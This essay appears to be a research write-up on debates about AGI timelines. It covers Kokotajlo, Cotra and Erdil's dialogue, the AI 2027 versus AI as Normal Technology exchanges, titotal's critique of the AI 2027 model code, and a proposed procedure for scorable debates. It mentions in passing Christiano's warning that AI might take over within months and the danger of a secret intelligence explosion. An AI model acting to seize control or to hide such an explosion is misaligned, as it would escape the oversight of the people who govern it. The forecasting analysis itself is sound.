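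Habryka doubted that extra engineers would help much if most progress came from computation. Kokotajlo, who worked on a team improving OpenAI's models, thought AI that did a remote engineer's job could make the team about ten times faster, even if the team's supply of chips grew no faster. Cotra expected such a speed-up, but only after people had spent time learning to work with the first systems. Three years later, this question had become the main disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil.

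### Saying in advance how far to move

Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a fast scenario in six stages, and each of the three said what probability they would give AGI by 2027 as each stage came true.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the dialogue | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 that can also operate a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
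| 2. Mid-2024: the model becomes a popular assistant that works on tasks in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a larger model plays board games and some video games decently at the first attempt | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Late 2025: millions treat it as a colleague, and reports say it has doubled AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does basically all the research at the company that built it | 95% | 87% | 95% |
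| 6. Late 2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Converting the percentages to odds shows how strong each person thought the evidence would be. From the start to stage 4, Kokotajlo's odds rise ninefold, Cotra's twelvefold and Erdil's nearly sevenfold. They therefore roughly agreed about how strong the evidence from the first four stages would be, and disagreed mostly about the starting probability. If all four stages came true on time, the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil would widen from 44 percentage points to 60.

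Only stage 5 closes the gap between the forecasts, and stage 5 is almost the arrival of AGI itself. Erdil's probability rises from 30% to 95% at that stage, a 44-fold increase in the odds, because he could hardly imagine AI doing all the work of an AI company without being AGI. Cotra objected that AI might automate the research and still be unable to do everything else. Erdil then said that if AI could do the research but could not run the rest of the company, he might move only slightly from 30%, or not at all. His probability could therefore differ by up to 65 percentage points depending on how he read one sentence in the scenario.

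One participant warned that the stages were too vague for anyone to say whether they had been reached. Some years later Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, a few months behind schedule. Nobody had said what they would believe if the stages were reached late, so it's unclear whether Erdil was by then committed to 30%.

### A test on Kokotajlo's own experiments

After a later dinner, Kokotajlo reported that he and Erdil had found a better test. Kokotajlo, who trained as a philosopher and does not write code, has many ideas for experiments on AI systems that he could carry out with a few engineers. The question was when AI assistants could replace those engineers for most of his ideas, leaving him to design the experiments and interpret the results. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within 4 years, while Erdil thought it probably would not happen within 15.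 If it happened within 4 years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and if not, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.

"Probably" could mean many things, but if Kokotajlo gave 60% to success within four years and Erdil gave 15%, success would favour Kokotajlo by 4 to 1 and failure would favour Erdil by about 2 to 1. Either result would be at least as informative to a listener as the Olympiad result was. The prediction also concerns useful work, where their expectations of AI differ most, rather than another examination. Its weakness is in how it would be judged, since Kokotajlo gave a few examples of his ideas but no fixed list, and he is the person best placed to say whether the assistants are good enough. If the four years run from the dialogue, they end in November 2027.

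### What the participants said afterwards

Around the start of 2025, several people returned to the dialogue as part of LessWrong's review of old posts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought most of its cruxes were still unresolved. He noted that AI was advancing much faster than in the scenario Erdil had described. OpenAI's revenue was on course for $30 billion in about three years instead of ten, and an Olympiad gold medal looked likely that year, less than two years after the dialogue instead of five. He also thought Kokotajlo's six stages had been somewhat too fast for 2024. Kokotajlo replied that the stages had been a thought experiment, about a year ahead of his median forecast.

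Cotra's timelines had become much shorter. In late 2023 she started a programme to fund new tests of AI agents, with tasks that took an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected AI to master them in two to three years, but it later seemed likely to take one to one and a half years. Another member disputed part of this evidence, pointing out that on one set of computer-security tasks, most models failed every attempt at almost all the problems that took people more than 40 minutes. The reply was that those times came from the fastest professional teams, so an ordinary specialist might need hours.

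Cotra had expected AI that could book flights and restaurants to arrive before AI that could do an hour's programming, but the programming AI came first. She said she would have agreed with Kokotajlo if both abilities had arrived as quickly as programming did. He did not count the lack of booking assistants as evidence against his view, because his 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like* had predicted useful assistants only for 2026.

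Erdil had cut his median for the remote jobs from 40 years to 30. He said revenue growth had impressed him most, while AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks and act on its own was improving at about the rate he had expected. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027. He had seen faster progress on the tests he cared about and slower releases of large new models, and the two roughly cancelled out.

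Kokotajlo also said that he and others had repeated the scenario exercise several times. Participants told him that the discussion was less valuable than having to write out their own median scenario, so later versions consisted mostly of writing. Greenblatt did not know how many participants had changed their minds. Their preference for writing is not evidence that it makes forecasts more accurate, but the 2023 dialogue gives that idea some support, because the revenue and Olympiad figures that showed Erdil to be too cautious came from the scenario he wrote, not from the crux about transfer that the three had worked to find.

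### Erdil and Barnett on economic growth

In 2025 Erdil recorded a long conversation with his colleague Matthew Barnett, who had some of the shortest timelines at Epoch. They compared their median estimates of when US or world output would first grow by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil gave about 35 years and Barnett gave 10 to 15.

Barnett's median for growth of 30% a year was 20 years or slightly more, even though he expected the necessary technology much sooner. He was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would produce such growth. At 75%, the growth does not become as likely as not until the date by which he gave the technology a 67% chance of arriving (0.5/0.75), well after his median for the technology.

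They agreed that AI would change the economy mainly by doing ordinary work, and less through brilliant AI scientists, but they disagreed about how soon it could do that work. Erdil argued that people overrate the abilities that few humans have. Raising computer chess from club level to world-champion level took about 100,000 times as much computing, counting gains from better software, which suggests that natural selection did little to make people good at chess. It probably acted much more strongly on abilities that nearly everyone has, such as assembling furniture or changing a plan when something goes wrong, so those are likely to be hard for AI.

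He gave the example of a puzzle with ten files, one of which contains a password worth $3. Opening a file costs $1, and finding the password takes about five attempts on average, so a sensible player wouldn't play. Language models usually started opening files. Barnett replied that people had proposed one such test after another and that AI had soon passed each one.

Barnett's best argument was that AI had caught up with humans in games, language and then mathematics, each within about ten years. If only three or four areas remained, they might take another 10 to 15 years. Erdil pointed out that the computing power used for AI had grown by nine orders of magnitude over that time and could not do so again. Barnett called this a very good point but did not offer a new date.

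He also asked whether Erdil had ever revised his forecast to a later date. A forecaster who can expect to keep revising in the same direction should make the whole change at once. Erdil thought he had made too few revisions to show a bias, but the ones he could recall had all been towards earlier dates. Before he knew much about AI, he had once expected growth of 30% a year to be some 200 years away.

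### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

The two met again on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast three years after the first dialogue. By then Erdil worked at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo's group had just moved its forecasts to 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) wrote that he had expected a debate, but that the two agreed on far more than he had anticipated. The probabilities in his summary refer to slightly different things from those in the conversation.

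| Whose wording | Event | Period | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's summary | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | "higher than 50%" | "around 20%" |
| Erdil | A "software-only singularity", in which AI makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months without more chips | The next three years | "over 50%", as Erdil describes it | "maybe" 10–20% |
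| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | During 2027 | "slightly more likely than not" | Not given |
| Kokotajlo | A large acceleration once that has happened | Not given | "More likely than not" | Not given |

Patel takes the top of the range Erdil gave and applies it to a shorter period, since three years from November 2026 run almost to the end of 2029. Kokotajlo divides the event into two steps. If he gave 75% to full automation before 2029 and 75% to a large acceleration afterwards, the probability of both would be 56%, which fits Patel's summary. At 60% for each, it would be only 36%. To score them, a listener would first have to choose one of these versions.

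On Patel's version of the numbers, an intelligence explosion before 2029 would favour Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's by at least 2.5 to 1 (0.50/0.20). If none happened, that would favour Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1 (0.80/0.50). Both men told Patel that the difference was not huge and that a serious plan was needed even at the lower figure. Much of the rest of their conversation was about whether to pause AI development and whether powerful AI would treat people well, and neither question depends much on these numbers.

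For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game sold on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

### Whether arguments or events moved them

Erdil has answered one question in similar enough terms for his answers to be compared. In November 2023 his median for AI that could do the remote jobs was 40 years away, or about 2063. In 2025 he told Barnett 30 years, or about 2055, and in another interview that year he told Patel about 2045 for AI able to do literally everything that people can do remotely. The two 2025 answers are ten years apart, which is more than the eight years between his 2023 answer and the one he gave Barnett. That is a reason for caution about all such medians. His 2040 date for full automation also suggests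 a shift toward earlier dates, but it does not belong in the same series because it may refer to a harder milestone.

He said he had moved because of revenue, and Cotra said she had moved because of AI's performance on tasks that take a few hours. She also cited other people's judgment, rather than an argument or an event, saying that she now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and others who knew the arguments and used the latest systems every day.

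Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. His group gave later dates in January 2026, including 2034 for superintelligence. He attributes the change to progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report. In August he gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November Lifland and colleagues named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest single reason for their move to 2027. thezvi reports that Lifland's own median had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

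Christiano, who had defended gradual change against Yudkowsky, warned in the same month that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Cotra had joined METR by then but had not worked on the report. Thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that she read it as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

None of these people said that an opponent's argument in one of the four exchanges had changed their date. The debates may still have influenced them, since people can misjudge what persuaded them and a good argument can take months to have an effect. But the lack of such reports fits what participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project said about their own changes of mind.

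The one clear case of an argument settling a disagreement came before the 2023 dialogue. Kokotajlo and Cotra had disagreed about how much AI would speed up AI research on the way to AGI. The researcher Tom Davidson then built that effect into a detailed model, Cotra took it into account, and the disagreement ended. She could examine the model's assumptions for herself and adjust them.

Events in 2026 also needed interpretation. thezvi asked why forecasters had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress. The data on everyday work that Naam used still supported the opposite conclusion. Argument can help people decide which of these measurements deserves more weight.

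Erdil may soon face a test he chose himself. In 2023 he said that an AI able to pick up an unfamiliar kind of video game within an hour would bring him much closer to the others' views. In 2025 he told Barnett that an AI's success at Pokémon games for which it had no walkthrough would shift his view more than revenue had. He now expects AI to beat any game on Steam in 2027. If it needs long practice on each game to do so, it will not have shown the quick learning he asked for, and he could consistently keep his median unchanged.

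## The dispute between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about dates but share much of their picture of where AI is heading. Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton, reject most of that picture in *AI as Normal Technology*. Between May 2025 and June 2026, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* met in an online debate, on a podcast, in a jointly written article and on stage. During the same period, an outsider read the code behind the *AI 2027* forecast and published what he found. Because the people and the subject hardly changed, the formats are easier to compare than usual, although each meeting could build on earlier ones.

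### The two positions

Both documents came out in April 2025. In *AI 2027*, AI first automates programming, which speeds up research until AI can do all the research itself. Superintelligence follows within months. These changes happen mostly inside the AI companies, so the wider economy looks much the same until 2028, when AI-run factories begin to spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. Narayanan describes four stages between a new technology and its effects: researchers create a capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and businesses, laws and social norms adapt. The last stage is the slowest, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades. They also argue that an AI's capability does not determine its power, because hospitals, banks and governments can decide what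 to let it do.

### An online debate in May 2025

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, hosted an online debate between Lifland and Kapoor on 6 May, moderated by one of its staff. According to MacKenzie's announcement, *AI as Transformative or Normal Technology*, they would debate whether a major turning point in superhuman AI was imminent or whether treating AI as human distorts public understanding and policy. Both claims could be true, so a listener's choice of side would have revealed little about their timeline.

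In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish reports that Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slower future was plausible, but thought it much more likely that rapid progress would continue and soon produce an AI remote worker far faster than a person. The concession required little change to Lifland's position, because his median for AGI was then 2031.

Kapoor and Lifland agreed that governments should require more openness about what AI models can do and should prepare for shocks to employment. They disagreed about how long people would keep checking AI's work. Kapoor expected many jobs to turn into this kind of supervision, while Lifland thought it would last only until AI could do the checking better. They could have turned this disagreement into forecasts, but dkalish's account includes no date or probability for it from either man.

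### A podcast debate in June 2025

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had met before, on Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), a podcast whose hosts look for common ground between people who disagree. Their debate on Bankless, *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), lasted about 70 minutes. Its hosts had prepared seven topics, starting with whether AI is a normal technology.

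Kokotajlo soon asked if he could put questions too, and invited Narayanan to describe an alternative to *AI 2027* and say when the two would diverge. Narayanan said that the world in 2027 would look more or less like the world in 2025. Kokotajlo said he thought so too, since his scenario does not transform the economy until 2028. An opponent's question had shown within minutes that Narayanan's prediction, though it sounded bold, could not distinguish their views.

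They then argued about superintelligence. Narayanan contrasted chess, where more computation improves play, with writing, which is limited by knowledge of the world and by how far any text can persuade a reader. He thinks most work resembles writing. Kokotajlo answered that his definition required an AI to be only slightly better than the best humans at every relevant task. When Narayanan asked why a slight advantage would cause a dramatic acceleration, Kokotajlo cited his team's estimate that such AI would make AI research 25 times faster. For the rest of the economy, he pointed to SpaceX, which he thinks makes progress about five times as fast as Boeing. Narayanan replied that one fast surgeon does little to speed up a hospital.

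About 35 minutes in, one of the hosts said he still could not identify the disagreement. Kokotajlo suggested that Narayanan did not expect superintelligence soon and did not think it would transform the economy quickly if it came. Narayanan agreed. Only the first of these disagreements is about when AGI will arrive.

Narayanan later said AI would bring only slight gains in efficiency to most sectors, but he made an exception for AI research, which he called "a purely computational problem". This was a concession to *AI 2027*, which depends on AI automating AI research, but nobody followed up on it. Kokotajlo disputed the size of the gains in other fields instead of asking how soon Narayanan expected this automation to happen.

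Other concessions were more explicit. Narayanan said that if very powerful AI arrived by the end of 2027, he would be "massively wrong" about timelines, and the world would be in a bad place unless research on controlling AI had sped up too. Kokotajlo said he would feel much more optimistic if superintelligence were another 15 years away. He also admitted his greatest worry about *AI 2027* was that it might encourage the arms race it describes.

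Near the end, the hosts asked what the world would look like in 2030. Narayanan expected AI to automate most jobs gradually, task by task, without replacing workers on a large scale, although he thought a few occupations might lose many jobs. Kokotajlo said there would probably be an economy of robots, mines and factories that could keep growing without people.

Neither Kokotajlo nor Narayanan gave a probability. If "probably" meant 60% and Narayanan would have said 2%, the absence of such an economy at the end of 2030 would favour Narayanan's view by about 2.5 to 1 (0.98/0.40), and its presence would favour Kokotajlo's by 30 to 1 (0.60/0.02). This was the clearest test to come out of the debate, but Kokotajlo's forecast was out of date five months later. His median for AGI itself was by then 2030, which left little time for AI to build such an economy before the end of that year.

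### A search for disagreements that produced a list of agreements

In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an article from this and other conversations, and the two sides rewrote it until both were satisfied that it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it that November in the magazine Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

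The article defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. The table lists the article's 11 agreed statements.

| Agreed statement | Date attached | Can anyone check it by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology, and automating parts of AI research will not speed it up dramatically | Until strong AGI | Partly |
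| 2. Strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be normal | Next decade | Only if strong AGI arrives |
| 3. AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | Possibly 2027 or 2028 | Partly |
| 4. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple chores | 2029 | No |
| 5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | None | No |
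| 6. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend | Present | Yes, but by expert judgement |
| 7. Today's AI should not control critical systems | None | No, a recommendation |
| 8. Openness, outside audits and reporting are beneficial | None | No, a recommendation |
| 9. Governments should build the expertise to follow AI | None | No, a recommendation |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None | No, a value judgement |
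| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one | None | No, a recommendation |

Cautious wording makes even the dated statements hard to score. The third statement is that most benchmarks will "likely" saturate soon, but the version with dates calls this only "possible" by 2027 or 2028. Someone who gave it a 20% chance and someone who gave it 90% could both have signed. The authors also "would not be that surprised" if AI could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029, but readers can't tell from this how likely they think that is.

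The authors had thought that AI might saturate even ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve completely. Whether it has done so depends on the set-up. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on its standard set-up in September 2026. The score was 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working context (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

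High benchmark scores would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how well benchmarks measure real work. Kapoor and Narayanan think they measure it poorly, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between scores and real work but considers it smaller, and it treats some tests of AI research skills as important evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone who trusts benchmarks less can expect AGI later even if they expect scores to rise just as fast.

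The agreement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 barely lasted a year. The *AI 2027* authors only just agreed with it at the time, with medians of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, a milestone much like strong AGI, would arrive before 2028. Most of that range is hard to reconcile with the agreement they had signed.

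METR's finding that AI had helped Anthropic roughly double its pace also casts doubt on the first statement. The article sets no threshold for "dramatic", so it is debatable whether a doubling qualifies. A footnote also qualifies the statement for *AI 2027*, which expected AI to stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI.

The second statement would be the most useful for scoring the dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. The *AI 2027* authors said only that superintelligence within the decade was more likely than not, so no single outcome by 2035 would refute them as clearly.

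One reader asked both sides what they would need to see in the next two or three years to change their minds. The authors did not answer this in the article, but they said they were working together on measures that would distinguish the two futures early.

Kapoor and Kokotajlo met again at a live recording of the technology podcast Hard Fork in a San Francisco arts centre. Hard Fork (2026) released the episode on 19 June. According to its summary, Kapoor argued that AI will spread like a normal technology and Kokotajlo argued that an unprecedented acceleration is close. The summary includes no new forecast or concession. The two shared the episode with other guests, and the show recommended their joint article as further reading.

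### What titotal found in the code

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, published a long critique of the model behind the *AI 2027* timeline. The model forecasts when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's programming much faster and more cheaply than a person. He had read the model's roughly 300 lines of code and plotted its output.

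His main objection was to one of its growth curves. The simpler version of the model tracks the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success, starting at 15 minutes in 2025. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months (4.5/0.1). On this curve, AI can therefore do tasks of any length by around the start of 2029, however short its tasks were at the beginning.

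The forecasters gave this curve about a 40% chance of being right. Another user tested the simulation by changing the starting length to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

titotal found other problems as well:

- The forecasters had put no uncertainty on the 10% figure, although it strongly affected the results.
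- The supposedly ordinary exponential curve also accelerated, because the model separately assumed that AI would speed up research.
- Run backwards, the model implied that AI progress was 66% faster than in 2022, while one forecaster's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3–30%.
- The write-up showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement.
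- A graph that the authors had shared widely did not come from the model.

He also showed that six different curves could arguably fit the few measurements available. The curves put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. He endorsed none of them and offered no date of his own.

Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors before it came out, and afterwards he and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 under their bounty scheme. They removed one argument for faster growth because titotal had shown that, if it was valid at all, it supported the opposite conclusion. Lifland also apologised for the graph. titotal had wrongly said that their write-up left out the RE-Bench dates, and apologised after finding them in a table.

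The authors at first said the critique would not significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later thought it might. In a longer reply, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they admitted "a few outright errors" but rejected most of titotal's criticisms and denied that the model was bad. They thought a flawed model combined with judgement was better than judgement alone. Correcting all the errors found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's settings.

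### What the live debates missed

None of the debates is known to have uncovered an error that moved a forecast by 27 months. The Bankless debate took place weeks before the critique, when the errors already existed. Kokotajlo explained the 25-fold speed-up in about a minute. His team had asked researchers how much they would slow down with less computing power, then reasoned that AI working 30 times as fast as people would have a thirtieth as much computing power for each unit of work. He left out the details to save time, and Narayanan could not check the calculation during the debate. Narayanan answered with a general argument about bottlenecks, which would have applied equally well to a sound calculation.

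titotal had time, the code and no audience waiting for a reply. He could also change an assumption and run the model again. thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised him for sharing his own code and letting the authors respond to a draft.

Close reading does not always find a model's errors, however. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had also run the simulation and distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but still missed many of the problems that titotal found. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes its case without a simulation, so nobody could find a comparable bug in it. A forecaster who publishes a model can therefore look less careful than one who publishes only an argument, even though readers can check much more of the model.

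titotal examined only the forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. Much of Narayanan's disagreement concerns what happens after that, and correcting the code would not affect his argument about hospitals and law firms. The podcast debate brought out this disagreement in just over half an hour, and the workshop showed that the two sides expected much the same in the next few years. Reading the code could not have revealed either point. But the written critique was far more useful for judging whether a forecast follows from its stated assumptions.

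It does not follow that the original date was wrong, since the same authors moved their forecasts earlier again in 2026.

### How each side reads the results

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in the first part of their scenario. The scenario reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 35 months, until March 2028. This simple extrapolation ignores any later acceleration.

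Scores on the individual measures varied widely. Coding uplift scored only 17%. In a reply quoted by Second Thoughts, someone involved in the grading explained that this score measured the pace of progress and was so low mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting level. A METR study published after *AI 2027* had found that AI tools slowed programmers down, so the authors concluded that their figure for early 2025 had been too high. The AI Futures Project thought that by late 2025 uplift had reached about the level it had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. Companies' revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario.

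The authors chose the quantities and graded themselves, so the result needs an outside check. The judges of Kulveit's bet may provide one in 2028. A fair grader must also decide which parts of the scenario were forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write down what it thought most likely on the main points, then added details it knew were individually unlikely, such as the exact goals an AI would develop.

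In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in newspaper articles about its revised timelines. It also changed its online model to show Kokotajlo's settings by default instead of Lifland's, to reduce confusion about whose forecast people were seeing.

Most of these measurements concern only the first of Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages. They could accept that AI met every benchmark prediction in *AI 2027* and still expect its effects to take decades. Revenue is closer to the later stages, because it shows that customers are paying for AI, but a company can buy AI without reorganising its work around it. In the podcast debate, Narayanan said that working habits had changed much more slowly than people had first predicted. Kokotajlo replied that they had changed about as fast as he had predicted. Narayanan later said that this kind of disagreement about the present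 is one reason informed people's forecasts differ so widely.

A faster pace of AI research should matter more to Narayanan and Kapoor. In the joint article, they expected shortages, such as a lack of real-world data, to keep self-improving AI from producing an intelligence explosion. They also quoted their earlier admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI began to improve itself. METR's findings at Anthropic are directly relevant to that condition, although a doubling in speed at one company is much less than the 25-fold increase in AI 2027.

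Because of those findings, the two sides now also have a near-term disagreement, which they could not find in July 2025. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. If Kapoor and Narayanan gave their own probability, the outcome could count for or against each side by the end of that year.

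## How to run a timeline debate so that it can be scored

Lifland and his colleagues' forecast for 2027 can count for or against their opponents only if the opponents also give a number. Live debates have rarely produced numbers that can be compared. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Narayanan gave no probabilities. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Erdil did, but for slightly different events. Organisers can avoid both problems by settling what the forecasts mean and how to score them before the debate.

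The table sets out a procedure in ten steps, most of which come from earlier exercises. "Tested" means that researchers have compared the step with an alternative, "tried" means that people have used it without a comparison, and "reasoned" means that it rests mainly on argument. No known timeline debate has combined all ten steps.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Both sides agree in writing on a milestone and its definition | Tried |
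| 2. Each side privately writes down its probabilities over dates and the course of events it expects | Tested on factual questions (the privacy only) |
| 3. They choose short-term questions on which their probabilities differ | Tested, but only by forecasters' own estimates of what they would learn |
| 4. Each side records how the answers would change its AGI forecast | Tried |
| 5. Each side restates the other's case until the other accepts it | Tested for its effect on attitudes, not on accuracy |
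| 6. They exchange written arguments before they speak | Tried |
| 7. The moderator asks for a number when a speaker is vague | Tried |
| 8. Both sides record their forecasts again | Tested as part of the Delphi method |
| 9. The organiser publishes everything | Reasoned, with a few favourable cases such as titotal's critique |
| 10. The parties name who will resolve the questions and when they will meet again | Tried in wagers, except for the second meeting |

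### Definitions and private forecasts

In 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but, according to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, could not agree on what "pause" meant. "AGI" is at least as open to dispute, and other milestones can be just as vague. One reader of Ord's *Broad Timelines* expected people to argue for years about whether AI had reached the point where it "could take over from humanity".

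The parties should therefore choose one milestone and look for cases where its definition fails. When McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) wrote forecasting questions about AI risk in *Conditional Trees*, they looked for events that would satisfy a question's wording but not its purpose, and for events that would do the reverse. Suppose the milestone is an AI company laying off all its software engineers, as a sign that AI can do their work. A company that went bankrupt would satisfy the wording, but one that kept idle engineers for legal reasons would not, even if AI did all their work. The definition also needs a rule for what happens to the forecasts if governments or companies deliberately slow AI development.

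Each side then sends the moderator a sealed forecast that gives probabilities for the same list of dates and assigns the remainder to "later or never". Sealing keeps the two sides from moving their dates closer together without learning anything, as participants in the Lorenz experiment did with their estimates.

The sealed forecast should also describe the next two or three years, because the description Erdil gave in the 2023 dialogue turned out to be a better test of his view than the agreed crux.

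### Questions that separate the two sides

If one side chooses all the questions, it can pick measures that suit its theory. Clark, Isch and colleagues, in *Assume a can opener*, propose giving rival research teams an incentive to find the conditions in which their own theory explains the results better. Forecasters could similarly each propose the same number of events that they expect and their opponent does not. Simon and Ehrlich could have agreed on a second wager this way, with half the trends measuring the environment and half how well people lived.

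Sceptics may find this difficult, because they mostly expect things not to happen. Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* suggests a way to get a prediction from them. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive accomplishment they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. Asking for the least impressive one stops a sceptic from choosing something safe, such as winning a Nobel Prize. One reader proposed putting the question to AI researchers in surveys and following up later.

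The same question came up in a November 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who doubts short timelines. The reasons for doubt in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* include AI's poor performance on truly novel tasks and its need for many examples to learn from.

The answer can be scored once both sides give a probability that AI will do the task. If the sceptic gives the task a 5% chance and the opponent gives it 40%, success would favour the opponent by 8 to 1 (0.40/0.05), while failure would favour the sceptic by only 1.6 to 1 (0.95/0.60). For balance, the moderator can ask the opponent for the most ordinary task that they would be very surprised to find AI still unable to do in two years.

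Popular questions are not necessarily informative. McCaslin and her co-authors interviewed 24 people for about an hour each, asking what events would change their view of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how much they would learn from a selection of these and from ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, they rated those from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as the popular ones. By their estimates, the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, one of the popular questions, offered 0.27% of the information they would gain from knowing for certain whether the extinction will happen, while a question about revenue from deep learning offered 1.68%.

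These results concern extinction, and a Turing test may be more informative about timelines than about extinction. They also rest on the forecasters' predictions of how they would react. But the interviewers asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening, and that rule would suit a timeline debate too. If one side puts 95% on an answer and the other puts 90% on it, getting that answer favours the first side by less than 1.1 to 1.

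The questions should also cover more than benchmark scores. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* compares the previous year's forecasts with what happened. The median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. Someone who had asked only about benchmarks would have missed both errors.

### How good questions go bad

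A benchmark can turn out to be faulty after people have made their forecasts. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja put an 85% probability on an AI system scoring over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by the end of August 2026. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those problems, all of which models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions, and some of the benchmark's problems had appeared in models' training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) rates the benchmark "Flawed".

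The audit makes Khoja's question much less useful. About 82 of the 500 problems have faulty tests, so a system that scores over 90% must pass more than 30 of them. It might pass them because it remembers the expected answers, in which case the question would resolve "yes" without showing much about programming ability.

Metaculus once considered an annual test to avoid this problem. Metaculus would choose new tasks each year without telling developers in advance, and forecasters would answer questions that resolved within a year. One commenter worried that a well-publicised contest would encourage developers to pursue higher scores and so speed up AI, and reported that at least three people connected with the research group Rethink Priorities tentatively agreed.

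Questions about real work can be ambiguous too. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites several estimates of how much AI speeds up work. An April survey of Anthropic's staff found an average coding uplift of 4, while METR's study found 1.2 at most. Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research work as a whole was 1.7. A question about whether coding uplift will exceed 3 by the end of 2027 must therefore name the study or survey that will settle it. A question about a benchmark must also name the set-up, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

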